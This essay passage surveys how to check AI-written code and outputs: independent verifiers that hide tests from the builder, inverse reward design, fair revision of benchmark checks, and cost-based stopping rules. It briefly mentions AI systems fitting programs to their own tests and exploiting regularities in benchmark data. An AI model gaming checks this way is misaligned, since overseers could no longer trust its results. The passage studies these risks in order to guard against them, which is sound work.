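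If a user answers a question wrongly, TiCoder discards every correct program, so Fakhoury and colleagues recommend letting users skip questions. The study's tasks were small, and the researchers told participants what each function should do. The study shows that concrete questions help people apply a purpose they already understand, but it didn't test whether the questions also reveal new needs, as grading did for the people whose criteria drifted.

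### Keeping the checks away from the builder

An AI system that writes both a program and its tests may misunderstand the task in the same way in both, or may fit the program to the tests. Sion and April propose that a separate verifier write the tests from the specification, initially without seeing the code. When the program fails a test, the builder receives the input, what the program did and the requirement it violated, but never the test itself.

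They tried this on three small web services with 46 planted faults. Tests written by the builder, Claude Sonnet 5.5, detected 85.1% of the faults on average over five runs. The same model working as a verifier in a fresh conversation detected 95.4%. It did better than the builder on 11 faults, worse on one and the same on 34, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.006). A verifier from another company detected 85.1%, the same as the builder, so using a different model didn't help here, though that model may have been weaker at the task.

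The builder's programs were all correct, so the study doesn't show that hiding the tests prevented cheating or shared misunderstandings. But the builder's tests were incomplete. For example, one service uses special codes to stop a retried payment from going through twice. The builder correctly tied each code to a user instead of a login session, but didn't write a test for this, so a later change could have broken it unnoticed. The verifier also raised questions that the specification left open, which the builder never did in its own tests.

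Independent tests also caused false rejections. At first they blocked a correct program in 14 of 15 runs, mostly because the researchers' own software couldn't run some of the tests and recorded them as failures. One of the builders noticed this and refused to change its code. After that fault was fixed, the tests still blocked a correct program in 8 of 15 runs, even though only 0.7% of them were wrong. A program has to pass every test, so a single wrong test can block it. If each test has a 0.7% chance of being wrong, a suite of 100 has about an even chance of containing at least one wrong test. Sion and April therefore want the person who decides on a release to see which tests the builder disputes and why, not just that the program was rejected.

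### Reading a stated objective as evidence

The usual way to treat a stated objective is as a complete account of what somebody wants. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat it instead as an observation from which an AI system can infer the real goal. Designers have certain situations in mind when they write a reward, so the system should interpret the reward in the light of those situations. By Bayes' rule,

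P(real goal | stated reward) ∝ P(stated reward | real goal) × P(real goal),

where ∝ means "is proportional to".

Suppose a designer tests a delivery robot on maps that contain only roads and grass, and writes a reward that penalizes driving on grass. The robot later comes to ice, which the reward doesn't penalize. The designer would have written the same reward whether ice was harmless or dangerous, because none of the maps had any. The missing penalty is therefore no evidence that ice is safe, and a cautious robot goes around it.

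The same reasoning applies to checks. The hospital's billing office would have written the same test whether or not allergies mattered to nurses, so an AI system shouldn't conclude from the test that it can leave allergies out.

The method starts with a set of possible goals and can't infer one outside that set. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) explains that it also assumes the designer knows the real goal implicitly and chose a reward that works well in the original setting. These assumptions fail when a billing test already accepts bad summaries, or when people are still working out the purpose. In those cases, the system can at least recognize that it is uncertain and ask for clarification.

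### Corrections and moved goalposts

Someone who can revise a check after seeing the results can abuse that power to get the result they want. A customer who doesn't want to pay might add a requirement that the delivered program doesn't meet, or a company might relax a test that its own model failed. Three conditions help to distinguish a correction from this kind of abuse.

Anyone who revises a check should give a reason that doesn't depend on who benefits, ideally from a source that predates the output. In *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, Xiao and Cai (2026) audited nine benchmarks that ask AI systems to apply written rules. One involves a tax form that tells the reader to subtract one line from another and enter zero if the result is negative. In one case, the program that produced the reference answers entered −1,090 instead and calculated a refund of $387 when the taxpayer owed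 $703. An AI system that followed the form would have been marked wrong. Correcting this error changed 27 of 300 reference answers, and anyone can confirm the reason by reading the form. When a benchmark gave identical cases different labels, Xiao and Cai did not choose replacements, because the conflict could come from wrong labels or from case summaries that had lost relevant details.

The reviser should also record each version. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) never edits an old release, but publishes each correction as a new one and compares results only within a release. *AusClinBench* (2026), which tests models on Australian clinical policy, lists every change with its date, including one that corrected an answer about rheumatic fever and rescored the stored replies.

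Finally, evaluators should apply the revised check to both old and new outputs. Buchanan and colleagues repaired 28 of Terminal-Bench's 89 tasks and ran 19 agents on both versions. Some scores rose by more than ten percentage points, and the two weakest agents did slightly worse, but the rankings stayed nearly the same, with a correlation of 0.958. GPT-4's score rose from 49% to 57% on another corrected benchmark, which *WorkBench Revisited* (2026) attributes to "the benchmark getting fairer, not the model getting smarter". Without rescoring GPT-4, a reader might have credited the eight points to newer models.

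Rescoring old outputs is fair only if the task hasn't changed. Xiao and Cai found a scoring program that deleted decimal points, turning $259,487.13 into 25,948,713. They could fix the program and rescore the existing answers, which raised acceptance by more than 80 percentage points for each of three models. In another task, the text given to the models left out a tax-rate table they needed. Adding the table creates a new task, so the models have to answer again. One Terminal-Bench repair also changed the task. Hidden tests had required a database file to stay exactly the same, and the maintainers added that rule to the instructions, so agents that had never seen it deserved another attempt.

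A new requirement can meet all three conditions even if nobody thought of it before. But one that reflects a real change of mind should apply only to later outputs. If a check has too many faults to repair, people can stop using it, as OpenAI did when it withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro.

### Fitting the check to known cases

A revision may catch only the failure that prompted it. If the database researchers had banned only the formula that the recomputing store used, another program could have exploited a different regularity in the benchmark's data. Using random values rules out all exploits of this kind. A simple precaution is to set aside some known bad outputs while revising the check, then test whether the new version catches them.

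A test written for one output can also wrongly fail others. Yao and colleagues tried a cheaper version of TestJack that examines a few patches for each task in depth and runs the resulting tests on the rest. On three benchmarks, it found 72.4% of the patches that the full audit had refuted, at 15.4% of the cost. But the full audit had refuted only 49% of the 1,863 patches that the cheaper version refuted. Yao and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to unclear task descriptions. A test that depends on one reading of an unclear sentence fails every patch that followed another reading. The cheaper version is useful for finding patches that a person should review, but not for rejecting patches automatically.

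Old repairs can also cause problems. Krentsel and colleagues give the example of a rule that doubles a program's waiting time because an outside service is slow, and that should be removed once the service gets faster. They suggest recording the reason, scope and owner of each such rule, and removing rules that no longer apply. Otherwise, repairs that each made sense can come to contradict one another and become hard to maintain, as happened with the rule-based expert systems of earlier AI.

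### When to stop

No amount of revision can guarantee that the requirements are complete, so people need some other reason to stop. Cost provides one. Yao and colleagues' figures imply that a full audit cost about $9 per passing patch. Suppose a review of a hospital summary also costs $9 and catches 80% of unsound ones. Reviewing every summary pays for itself as long as

share unsound × 0.8 × harm per unsound summary > $9.

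If 25% of the summaries are unsound and each unsound one does $100 of harm, a review prevents $20 of harm on average and is worth doing. As the check improves and the unsound share falls, the same review eventually costs more than it saves. The table shows when that happens. It also shows how large a fresh random sample must be for the 3/n rule to show that the share is low enough, provided every summary in the sample is sound.

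| Harm per unsound summary | Reviewing every summary stops paying below | Sound summaries needed, with no failures |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 11% unsound | about 27 |
| $1,000 | 1.1% | about 270 |
| $10,000 | 0.11% | about 2,700 |

The harm should include what happens to patients, not just what the hospital pays. The sample has to be fresh because the staff have already fitted the check to the summaries they read before. They also shouldn't keep revising and sampling until they get a clean sample by luck. If the unsound share stays at the limit, each round has about a 5% chance of a clean sample, so ten rounds have a 40% chance of at least one. A team that plans up to five rounds can keep the total risk of this below 5% by using an upper bound of about 4.6/n instead of 3/n, where n is the sample size.

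Where a single failure could be disastrous, no practical sample is large enough, and the remaining options are to limit what the output can do or not to use it. By contrast, a claim as narrow as the correct addition of two 8-bit numbers can be settled permanently. For most outputs, a decision to stop testing is valid only while the conditions it was based on stay the same. If the hospital starts treating children, or changes the AI model that writes its summaries, it needs a new sample.
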